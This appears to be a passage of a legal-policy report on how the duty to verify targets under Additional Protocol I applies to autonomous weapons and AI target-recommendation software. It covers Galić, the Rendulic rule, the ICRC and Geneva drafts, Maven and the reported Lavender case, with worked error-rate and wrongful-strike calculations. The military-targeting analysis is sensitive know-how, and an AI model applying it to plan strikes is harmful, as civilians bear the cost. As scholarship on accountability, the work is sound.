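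The treaty does not specify who has to stop an attack. Quéguiner places the duty on everyone carrying out the attack, so a pilot who sees a red cross on the target's roof must suspend the attack, report the sighting and ask for confirmation. The United Kingdom declared when it ratified the treaty that the duty binds only people with the authority and practical ability to cancel or suspend the attack (declarations collected by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). An analyst who notices that the software has flagged a wedding party may not have that authority, though the duty of constant care presumably requires the analyst to tell someone who does.

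### Doubt about the target

Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Read literally, this would prevent most attacks, since some doubt nearly always remains. The British government therefore confined the rule to "substantial doubt" that persists after a commander has assessed the information, and denied that it overrides the duty to protect the commander's own troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of its troops.

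The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) made the rule more workable in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), its judgment on a general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. It held that soldiers must not attack a person if, in the circumstances and with the information they have, it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

Article 52 contains a narrower presumption about objects. If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using a house, a school or another normally civilian object for military action, they must presume it is not being used that way. The presumption applies when the attacker knows what an object normally is but not how the enemy is using it. Strictly read, it does not cover an officer who cannot tell whether a shape in a drone image is a rocket launcher or a crane lorry, though the officer must still do everything feasible to find out.

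### States outside the treaty

About 175 states have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined either. Customary law still requires much the same checking from states outside the protocol as the protocol requires from its members, and it also covers civil wars, which are outside the protocol's main scope. Quéguiner regards the duty to verify targets as a codification of existing law, and the ICRC's study of customary law includes constant care among its rules. In the Galić case, the tribunal held that the ban on attacking civilians is customary in every armed conflict, and that applying it in practice requires all feasible precautions to verify the target.

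The United States long disputed the presumption of civilian status. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted by the legal site Lawfare, stated that customary law contained no such presumption and that no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. One reason, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, was concern that a presumption would encourage fighters to hide among civilians and so put more civilians at risk.

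The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* finds that this brings the United States closer to the protocol, but the wording still differs. The protocol's presumption applies as long as there is doubt, while the manual's ends once the information "indicates" a military objective, and the passage does not specify how strong that indication must be.

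### Where the reasonable commander comes from

Lawyers built the "reasonable commander" test from the word "feasible" in Article 57, from court judgments and from what governments declared when they joined the treaty. The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in the article.

Canada, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander deciding whether to wait for a second drone to check a building may therefore consider the danger to soldiers under fire, but must also weigh the danger to the people inside if nobody looks again.

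The rule against hindsight goes back to General Rendulic's acquittal over the destruction in northern Norway. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges thought they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and the Russians had land routes and ships they could use to pursue him.

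Many governments wrote a similar rule into their declarations but described the commander's information differently. Austria referred to information "actually available", while the United Kingdom and Canada referred to information "reasonably available", which can include things a commander did not know but could easily have found out. Belgium was the most explicit, referring to relevant information that was available and that it had been feasible to obtain. If a drone could have flown over a courtyard in five minutes without putting anyone at risk, a commander who never sent it can arguably be judged on what it would have filmed.

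In Galić, the tribunal tested for excessive harm by asking what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available. A commander can fail this test by gathering too little information, or by drawing a conclusion from it that no sensible officer would have drawn.

### Honest belief and reasonable belief

"Good faith" in the American proposal of March 2026 can mean only that the commander sincerely believed the target was lawful, or it can also require that the commander had adequate grounds for that belief.

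In a hypothetical case, a major's software has found eight enemy mortars in eight days. On the ninth day it marks a courtyard as another mortar position. Nobody is firing from the courtyard, no troops are in danger, and a drone could be overhead in fifteen minutes. Sincerely believing that the software never makes mistakes, the major orders a strike at once. The strike kills a plumber, whose stack of drainpipes the software had misidentified as a mortar.

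The major acted lawfully if honest belief is enough, but if the belief must also be reasonable, the major broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, because eight successes do not prove that a machine is infallible and waiting would have done almost no harm. If mortar shells from the direction of the courtyard had been landing on the major's troops, a fifteen-minute wait might have led to several deaths, and the same decision could well have been lawful under both standards.

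Reasonableness alone is not enough either. Suppose every report correctly identifies a building as a barracks, but an officer believes it is a school and orders an attack in order to kill children. A reasonable officer with the same reports would also have attacked, so judging the order only by its reasonableness would overlook this officer's intent.

Rendulic's case shows how hard it is to judge sincerity. The tribunal asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment", and found that he had. Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises historians' findings that Rendulic probably did not think it militarily necessary to destroy the whole region. The plan came largely from Josef Terboven, who ran occupied Norway for the Nazis, and Hitler approved it. The judges seem to have taken Rendulic's account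 of the military situation at face value. An investigator can more easily check whether a drone was available than what a general believed.

Hayashi concludes that the law now requires mistakes in combat to be both honest and reasonable. He adds that attackers who make mistakes because they failed to check their information act unreasonably and in bad faith. On this view, the major in the courtyard case did not act in good faith, even if the belief was sincere, and the two tests mostly lead to the same result.

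The American position is somewhere between the two readings. The Law of War Manual refers to commanders' good faith and lets them rely on available information, whether they observed it themselves or got it from "other persons or means". A Lieber Institute commentary on the Manual's 2023 revision describes this as slightly awkward, arguing that international law requires attackers to consider all relevant and reasonably available information. The 2023 draft articles from the United States and its allies would require due diligence as well as good faith. American lawyers would therefore probably not defend the major, but an officer who reads only the words "good faith" could easily take them to mean sincerity.

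### When a machine's output is enough

Article 57 does not require commanders to see a target themselves. They usually rely on analysts, pilots, satellites and informants, and Quéguiner accepts that people who plan attacks will seldom know the target first-hand. The "other persons or means" in the American manual presumably include software. A machine's output can therefore count as information, and sometimes it may be all the information a reasonable commander needs. If a ship's computer matches a signal to a type of radar that only enemy warships carry, and no friendly or neutral vessel is within fifty miles, a further check may add very little.

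The case is weaker if the machine does not directly measure what the army wants to know. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used intercepted satellite phone signals to locate Iraqi leaders. Quéguiner points out that tracing a phone does not necessarily lead to its owner, who may have changed phones before the attack. A bomb could therefore hit the wrong person even if the equipment located the phone with perfect accuracy. Software that flags people for their travel or contacts has a similar weakness, because a fighter's cousin may take the same trips and call the same people.

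Confirmation is more reliable when it comes from a source independent of the software. An analyst who looks at the same image the software used, already labelled "launcher", may simply agree with the label. A second program trained on the same pictures may repeat the first one's mistakes. Footage from another angle, or a report from a patrol that does not know the software's conclusion, is a much better check. The Cove proposes that, before a strike, an Australian legal officer ask whether the unit can identify the target as lawful using verification "independent of the AI", and that a second person approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk.

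A confidence score needs checking too. A score of 0.94 can be taken to mean that the label is right 94 times in 100 only if someone has tested such scores against correct labels, preferably in a place similar to where the army is now fighting.

### Not knowing the error rate

Commanders who do not know how often the software is wrong have a good excuse if they were given false test results, but not if they left the test report unread. The case is less clear when a partner country supplies a recommendation but refuses to share its test results. A commander who knows that the results are missing also knows that the output's reliability is uncertain, and can treat the output as a reason to look more closely instead of as proof.

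The Hostages tribunal rejected a similar excuse. It held that generals who received incomplete or inadequate reports had to ask for supplementary ones, and could not use their failure to do so as a defence. The ruling concerned commanders governing occupied territory, so it applies to attacks only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly good, because a report that gives an error rate for deserts and none for towns is plainly incomplete to an officer fighting in a town.

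Similar questions arise without AI. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) argues that people who decide on attacks need to understand intelligence and how analysts produce it to identify military objectives, judge proportionality and take effective precautions. Officers who use AI need to know roughly what the software looks for, where it has failed, and whether anyone has tested it in similar conditions, but they do not need to be able to rebuild its neural network. In August 2026, the ICRC asked the Geneva group to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", which would help to provide that knowledge.

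If nobody has measured the software's error rate, much of the blame probably belongs above the commander, with the officials who fielded it. Quéguiner describes a similar division in ordinary intelligence work, where the intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information and commanders for careless decisions based on reliable information.

### Who sets the pace

How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with eight seconds to stop an incoming missile can lawfully check far less than a headquarters planning next week's raid. When a target appears suddenly, Quéguiner allows faster procedures based on criteria set in advance, but says they must still leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's research on Iraq in 2003, which found that assessments of likely civilian harm worked rather well for pre-planned targets. For sudden targets,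 the assessments were often not precise enough, which often led to disproportionate bombing.

The Pentagon also wants its lawyers' advice to let commanders act quickly. In a statement on the 2023 manual, reproduced by the Lieber Institute, its general counsel affirms that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information available. This is true up to a point, since no rule requires a commander to keep checking until the enemy has escaped or killed someone.

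The difficulty arises when an army creates the time pressure itself. A crew facing an incoming missile can't choose how long it has to decide. But if a headquarters buys software that proposes hundreds of targets a day, assigns two people to review them and demands decisions by evening, its commanders have caused the shortage of time. They could add reviewers, raise the threshold for flagging a target, or set most of the proposals aside until someone has time to review them.

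Article 57 does not explicitly forbid such a pace. A commander could argue that striking many targets quickly will shorten a battle and save lives, and the declarations on feasibility allow for military considerations. But the commander has to explain what would be lost by waiting, for each target or at least each kind of target. A rocket crew about to fire is a more urgent target than a clerk asleep at home, even if the software lists both on the same morning.

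The duty of constant care might apply to the decision to set the pace, since it covers military operations and not just attacks. This argument depends on Quéguiner's view that constant care is an independent duty, and it is weaker for decisions made long before any operation, such as a peacetime staffing plan. Even on a narrower reading, a commander who approves a strike must do everything feasible to verify the target. If there was time to check it properly and the only obstacle was a quota, a lawyer would have trouble arguing that the check was not feasible.

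### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an army observes 10,000 people, of whom 200 are lawful targets and 9,800 are civilians. Its software flags 90 per cent of the lawful targets and 5 per cent of the civilians, which gives 180 correct flags and 490 wrong ones. Only about 27 per cent of the 670 people flagged are lawful targets, although the software correctly classifies about 95 per cent of all 10,000 people.

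Human reviewers then go through the flags. The table shows how the result depends on what they catch.

| Review | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Removes 10% of wrong flags and no correct ones | 180 | 441 | 29% |
| Removes 80% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones | 162 | 98 | 62% |
| A second review as good as the 62% one, and independent of it | 146 | 20 | 88% |

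The weak review changes almost nothing. If it also removed 10 per cent of the correct flags, the share would stay at 27 per cent, the same as if the army discarded one flag in ten at random. The last row assumes the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If the same misleading photographs fool both reviewers, the improvement will be much smaller.

One person spending 20 seconds on each flag could review all 670 in under four hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 112 hours, or an eight-hour day for fourteen people. Whether the longer review is feasible depends on the unit and its situation. A large headquarters that is not under attack could probably find fourteen analysts, but a battalion in retreat could not.

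Whether an attack is lawful depends on the information about that target, not on these figures alone. Article 57 sets no minimum percentage, whether 62, 88 or any other. The average also hides large differences between targets. A commander could lawfully attack a flagged person seen on video carrying a rocket launcher, but not one who has only made a suspicious telephone call. Even if a flag is correct, the attack could still be disproportionate, for example if the fighter is at home with six children.

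Before the software ran, each person observed had a 2 per cent chance of being a lawful target, and a flag raises this to 27 per cent. A flagged person is therefore still nearly three times as likely to be a civilian as a lawful target, even though the flag in one sense "indicates" a lawful target, to use the American manual's word. An officer who knew this and attacked on the flag alone could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the person was a combatant. After the better single review, nearly four in ten of the people left on the list are civilians. If the officer knows nothing else about a particular person on that list, this seems to be substantial doubt even by the British standard.

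A real army would not know that there were 200 lawful targets, so it could not work out the 27 per cent in advance. It could estimate the figure by picking 50 flags at random and investigating them thoroughly before attacking anyone. At ten minutes each, this would take just over eight hours, though identifying someone may well take longer. The estimate would be rough, but good enough to tell 27 per cent from 90. An army that had time to do this but didn't would struggle to argue that it could not have known the software's error rate.

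Review times show less than they seem to about how well reviewers catch errors. A reviewer may see within twenty seconds that a supposed fighter is a child, or may study a blurred photograph for ten minutes and learn nothing. The army has to measure how many wrong flags its reviewers remove, for instance by slipping in cases whose answers it already knows. If it records only review times, it cannot tell whether it has the review that leaves 441 civilians on the list or the one that leaves 98.

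## What must a person know and limit before activating an autonomous weapon?

An officer who doubts a flag on a screen can investigate it before attacking. The user of an autonomous weapon must deal with such doubts before launch, when the vehicle that will fit the target profile may still be parked in a garage. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

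Suppose a commander launches a munition at 9:00 to search a valley for self-propelled guns, and it attacks one at 10:40. At 9:00, the commander cannot know whether the gun will be in an open field or beside a clinic, or whether its crew will still be inside. The commander can only judge the likely effect of attacking guns in that valley that morning.

### Every strike the weapon might make

The ICRC treats each time a weapon selects and hits something as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, when activating the weapon, the commander must make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, allowing for changes that a person could reasonably foresee. The law on landmines offers a precedent, because several of its rules apply when soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

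American officials let more strikes count as a single attack, and the difference affects proportionality. If a dozen munitions strike an enemy's air-defence radars to clear the way for bombers, even the ICRC accepts that the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the whole operation. But if the same munitions are used over a week to destroy unconnected lorries, the commander has to weigh the harm around each lorry against the value of destroying that lorry alone.

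Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would rule out any weapon that ever makes mistakes. But elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A commander can do that if the possible outcomes are few enough to think through, and most of the proposed conditions would reduce their number. The Geneva group listed many of these conditions in its December 2025 draft but dropped several from the text it adopted in September 2026.

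### Understanding the weapon

The ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon should understand how its sensors work, what its target profile consists of, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect it, just as a commander who orders a strike with a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can block the laser. For example, the user of a munition that recognises vehicles by engine heat ought to know that it may miss a tank that has been parked all night and detect a bread van that has just stopped.

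The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) addresses part of this through rules on the interface, the screens and controls that operators use. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for instance by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules guard against accidents in which an operator wrongly expects the system to wait for approval.

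The interface rules do not require the screen to show how often the weapon misidentifies things or where it has been tested. The directive requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", but those personnel could be engineers far from the launch site.

Under the December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS, states were to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The chair softened this in September. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would only require states to ensure that it is possible. His concern was reasonable, since no government can guarantee that an officer has taken in a briefing. But a state could arguably satisfy the softer wording by providing a clear manual, even if nobody using the weapon had read it.

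### Predictable and explainable effects

Some autonomous weapons may be impossible to understand well enough, however much the user studies them. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because launching one is like firing without seeing the target. It is particularly worried about software that keeps learning after activation, since the weapon may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. It also points to swarms, in which many drones react to one another and may together behave in ways that nobody would expect from any single drone's program.

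The paper also says that weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, which seems too broad. Engineers can train an image-recognition program and then freeze it before launch, so that it always gives the same answer for the same picture. Nobody can list all the pictures it would get wrong, but testers can measure how often it goes wrong in conditions like those of the mission. Gunners rely on similar knowledge, since they know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land.

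The comparison with shells is limited because shells scatter around a point the gunner chose, whereas a munition that misidentifies vehicles can do so anywhere in its search area.

Explanation of how the software works is mostly useful before the launch decision or after the strike. A reviewer who learns that the software relies on the shape of a vehicle's shadow can ask for tests at noon, when shadows are short, and an investigator can use the same information to work out why the weapon hit a crane. A commander about to launch mainly needs to know the circumstances in which the weapon fails. Human Rights Watch (2026) nonetheless urged delegates in September to preserve explainability along with predictability, reliability and traceability.

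### Only objects that are military by nature

Under the law of armed conflict, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A hill may qualify because of where it is, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge because the enemy is about to cross it. These objects can lose that status within hours if the troops leave or the enemy takes another road. A warship or a military radar is much less likely to lose it between a weapon's launch and impact.

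This is why the ICRC wants to restore the clause that limits autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Such objects are also usually easier for a sensor to recognise. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlike a merchant ship's, but a utility truck full of soldiers looks much the same as one full of fleeing civilians.

The restriction would not prevent every bad strike. A tank would still fall within the restriction when its crew is surrendering, or when it has broken down outside a school. The weapon might also mistake a combine harvester for a tank. The commander would still have to assess the likely harm to people near the target.

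An army fighting insurgents could object that the clause favours them. The army's armoured vehicles would be open to autonomous attack, while fighters in pickup trucks would be exempt, which might encourage more of them to use civilian vehicles. The army could still attack a pickup that a person had selected. This answers much of the objection, but a person could not select the pickup if jamming prevented anyone from seeing it in time.

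According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar targets, so the restriction would change little now. The ICRC also reports that militaries are developing weapons for a wider range of targets. As they succeed, they will have to give up more to accept the restriction.

### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that it seeks to ban only two categories of autonomous weapon, one of which is unpredictable weapons.

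A person's legal status can change in seconds and may depend on what the person intends. A civilian who steals rifles from a barracks to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. The ICRC notes that there is no agreed signal for surrender. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, crawl towards enemy lines or wave their arms in pain.

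Military lawyers could reply that artillery also kills people who are trying to surrender, because a shell cannot detect a white flag. If armies may shell a trench, it seems odd to forbid a munition that attacks only people carrying rifles. This reply is strong for a single munition launched at a trench that someone has just observed, but weaker for a swarm, which might seek out each survivor of the first strikes, including the wounded. The ICRC warns that such use could amount to denying quarter, the long-forbidden practice of fighting so as to leave no survivors.

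A sentry gun on a closed border is perhaps the best case against a complete ban. If a fence and a minefield keep civilians away, nearly everyone who approaches the gun will be a soldier. But North Korean soldiers have defected by walking across one of the world's most heavily guarded borders, and a gun that fired at every human shape would have killed them.

The ban would still let armies use drones that only lock on to a target someone has already picked, because the ICRC's definition doesn't count them as autonomous. An operator could choose a particular soldier on the video and let the drone follow that soldier through the final dive, even if jamming then cut the link. But the army could no longer send drones beyond radio range to search for people autonomously.

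States have banned some weapons for use against people while allowing similar ones against equipment. For example, most states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC also cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone had used them in battle. If the reports about the Kargu-2 drone in Libya are right, autonomous weapons may already have attacked people, which makes that precedent less encouraging.

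### Time, area and number of strikes

The longer a weapon searches, and the more ground it covers, the more civilians it will encounter. A simple formula gives the number of wrongful attacks to expect:

E = rate × area × time × error

Here the rate is the number of civilian vehicles resembling the target that enter each square kilometre per hour, and the error is the chance that the weapon wrongly attacks each one. In an invented example, the rate is 0.02, or one such vehicle per square kilometre every fifty hours, and the error is 5 per cent. Searching 4 square kilometres for half an hour gives an E of 0.002, or one wrongful attack in 500 such missions on average. Searching 100 square kilometres for 10 hours gives an E of 1, or one per mission on average.

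| Mission | Rate | Area (km²) | Hours | Error | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short search of a small area | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.002 |
| Long search of a large area | 0.02 | 100 | 10 | 5% | 1 |
| Long search with better software | 0.02 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Short search beside a busy road | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 |

Even if engineers cut the error rate by four-fifths, the long search would still be a hundred times more dangerous than the short one. The short search would become as dangerous as the long one if the commander moved it to a place with a hundred times the traffic.

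The calculation assumes that traffic is steady and evenly spread, that the weapon examines every similar vehicle once in each square kilometre it enters, and that its mistakes are independent. It also assumes enough munitions to attack everything the software selects, and that nobody intervenes. Some of these assumptions make E too high. For example, a lorry that crosses ten squares is counted ten times. Leaving out the vehicles already in the area at the start makes E too low. A single munition with one warhead can make at most one wrongful attack. On the long search, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of making one if it did not find a real target first.

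No treaty sets a maximum for E, but the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The long search seems to fit that description, while a commander could fairly say that the short one does not. An attack with a low E can still be unlawful, because the formula does not count bystanders killed when the weapon hits the right target.

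The American directive limits an autonomous weapon's operating time and area to what the commander intends, without giving figures. This should prevent a munition from straying outside the intended area, but it allows a ten-hour search of 100 square kilometres if the commander intends one. According to Digital Watch, the Geneva group's 2023 report called for limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, also without giving figures.

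In December 2025 the draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS added the number of engagements to the things that states should limit. This helps most when the target profile is faulty. If the profile matches local fire engines, for example, a limit of two strikes would not protect the crews of the first two, but somebody would have to look at the results before a third was hit.

The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, which would bring the rate in the formula close to zero. Such situations are common in the open sea and in some deserts. Elsewhere an army might have to keep civilians out, as the amended CCW protocol on mines requires through fencing and monitoring. This is practical around a base but not in enemy territory, where people can return to a village an hour after a reconnaissance drone has filmed it empty.

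### Being able to stop it

A commander who can recall a weapon does not need to foresee everything. In 1907 states agreed to forbid unanchored naval contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. The ICRC proposes a similar rule for autonomous weapons, under which users should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, to the maximum extent feasible. If that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself effectively.

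The Geneva draft of December 2025 called for weapons that users can deactivate in time "and/or" that contain a deactivation mechanism, so a state could choose the mechanism alone. The two are far from equivalent, because a mechanism such as a timer cannot react to a school bus stopping beside the target. A timer mainly prevents the munition from staying active in a field for years or attacking after the battle has moved on.

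Recall also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace. A designer could have the munition return or ditch itself if it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat it with a jammer. Even a perfect link is useful only if somebody is watching and reacts in time, which depends on how people behave when they supervise machines.

### Training

The American military services must certify their operators' training. They must also periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere with it.

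The certification covers operators but does not mention commanders. A commander who decides to search 100 square kilometres for ten hours may therefore have had less formal instruction than the operator who types in the coordinates. A sensible commander will ask the operator for advice, but a junior operator may hesitate to call a superior's plan dangerous.

Training also goes out of date. A crew that learned how the weapon behaves in a desert may be using it outside a city two years later, after several software updates. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS tried to deal with this by tying training to the "anticipated circumstances" of use, which helps if the army correctly predicts where it will fight.

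### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for actions that respond to reasons and come from a process they have made their own.

Their first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is to change a relevant fact. For example, if a rocket crew surrenders, the reason for attacking it disappears, so a weapon that attacks anyway fails the test. Adding a human operator doesn't help if the operator cannot see the crew.

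The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Dividing the duty of care among many people can leave this condition unmet. If only the tester knows that the software confuses cranes with launchers, and only the commander knows about the building site, there may be nobody who understands what the weapon is likely to do in that town.

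Neither condition requires anyone to be in or on the loop. The philosophers use the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", but they partly agree with American officials, who separate judgement from manual control. Tracking is stricter than the American directive because it requires the weapon to respond to what matters when it strikes, so a careful judgement at launch may not be enough.

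The test is hard to turn into a rule. Both conditions are matters of degree, and the philosophers do not say what degree is enough. People also disagree about which reasons are relevant. A munition that ignores surrender might track its commander's reasons perfectly if the commander wanted no prisoners, so the law or a moral theory has to exclude such reasons.

### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

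A close-in defence gun is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final two kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves a sailor little time to stop the gun if it has picked the wrong target. The important judgement comes earlier, when the captain decides to switch the gun to automatic.

The captain can know a good deal at that point. The gun covers a small area around the ship, which the crew is already watching on radar, and its target profile describes a small, fast object heading for the ship. Hardly anything civilian fits that profile. The gun may stay on for hours, so it does not meet a strict time limit, but E remains low because the rate is close to zero. If a helicopter is due to land, the captain can switch the gun off.

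Mistakes still happen. During the Gulf War in 1991, the automatic gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*. The chaff resembled a target closely enough to trigger the gun, and a friendly ship was in the area.

A long-range loitering munition is a harder problem for its commander because it may search for hours in a place the commander has seen only in photographs from the day before, and civilians can come and go without anyone telling headquarters. The type of target also matters a great deal. A munition that homes in on the signals of a particular air-defence radar may search a large area with little risk of choosing a civilian object, although the radar could be next to a block of flats. If the same airframe hunts for lorries that carry rockets, the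 situation is much closer to the long search in the table.

The commander can make the second mission more like the first by waiting until a scout drone finds the launchers, then limiting the munition to a few square kilometres and half an hour, though some launchers will escape. The commander may also have a drone that an operator can steer and call off. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the steerable drone could destroy the launchers with less danger to civilians, the law may require the commander to use it.

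## How does the standard apply when AI only recommends targets?

The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge its strikes in advance because nobody will choose each target later. With a decision-support system, a person still makes that choice. For example, software might mark a building as a rocket store, and an officer might click to approve it for bombing by an ordinary aircraft. The officer has made the final decision, but may know nothing about the building except what the software displayed.

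### The gap in coverage

Most rules on autonomous weapons do not cover software that only recommends targets, because an attack in which an officer approves each target usually falls outside both the American and the Geneva group's definitions of an autonomous weapon.

Oddly, the directive may require two rounds of approval from senior officials in Washington for a new munition that searches an empty sea for one type of warship radar, but it requires none for a program that proposes hundreds of buildings in a city as targets. The program may have far more influence over who dies. Just Security notes that in the war with Iran, AI was already automating or advising on parts of an attack that come before and after anyone aims a weapon.

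The law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's ethical principles still bind the people who use the software. But the directive's rules on testing, training and controls don't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon, so the directive doesn't specify what the screen must show a reviewer or how the army must test the recommendations.

There is a case for leaving the gap open. Armies have always relied on analysts without requiring three senior officials to approve each one. If the officer assesses the target properly, the software has only supplied information, and the ordinary duty to verify targets is enough. However, software can propose several hundred targets overnight or repeat one mistake in every headquarters at once, which an analyst can't do.

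Delegates in Geneva have worried for years about human input that is merely nominal. In March 2026, according to Varella, Stop Killer Robots told them that the central theme of the talks was how to keep the quality and substance of human decisions from eroding. Nominal input also complicates the definition of an autonomous weapon. Suppose a system finds and chooses a target, then fires once an officer clicks "yes". The officer does so every time, within two seconds. If the click counts as intervention, an army could take almost any autonomous weapon outside the rules by adding a button. If it does not count, somebody has to decide how much thought a click requires, and the same system might change category when officers are too busy to give it that much thought.

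The Geneva chair has stated that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. A weapon that could fire without the click is therefore still autonomous, because requiring the click is only a setting. The statement doesn't cover software that has no connection to a weapon and only sends a list to an officer.

### From a record to a strike

Targeting often starts with an old record. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) keeps a list of possible fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades from satellite photographs and other intelligence. Military lawyers scrutinise the list and would remove a site identified as a school.

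Software then helps turn records and new data into proposals. The main American program is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, for example by the fuel and munitions each would take. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

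In the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, human reviewers check the target again. If something seems wrong, they would normally ask for image-analysis software to check satellite pictures for changes. A commander then approves or rejects the strike.

Human judgement can weaken at each of these steps even if nobody skips one. For example, an analyst might write that a building is "probably" a barracks, but the database stores "barracks" and the reviewer sees only a red symbol on a map. The reviewer can reject the target but can't see that the analyst was unsure. The commander might assume that the reviewer has looked for civilians, while the reviewer assumes that someone checked for them when the site went on the list.

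Software may also draw attention to the wrong things. The Cove cites the Australian analyst Peter Layton, who argues that AI favours what people can quantify, and easier targets over harder ones. A building's dimensions are easy to enter in a database, but the database may not record that children arrive there at eight in the morning.

Several people can therefore approve a target conscientiously and all be wrong, because they all relied on one record.

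### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza prompted the first big public argument about software that recommends targets. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender proposed people. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

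According to Abraham, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. They reportedly did so even though a check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about one time in ten.

If the figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Reviewing each name for ten minutes would have taken 30 people the same 26 days, and a large intelligence service could manage that. Checking the target's sex would catch very few errors, since any man the software had wrongly marked would pass. An error rate of one in ten would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The number of unlawful targets could be higher, because the sample reportedly tested for links to Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza, and a link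 to it does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify militants, said analysts must examine each target independently, and called the article's figures "baseless in fact".

The systems therefore exist and have been used to support targeting, but the review times, the error rate and the length of the list remain allegations. Abraham's sources were insiders who gave detailed accounts, but outsiders cannot check those accounts against the army's logs. Calling Lavender a database also leaves much unresolved, because a database can determine who dies if officers act on its output without checking other sources.

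The Cove argues that the episode exposes a failing whichever account is true. Either the army's procedures were inadequate for the pace, or they were adequate but too poorly documented to withstand an independent review.

### Maven in the war with Iran

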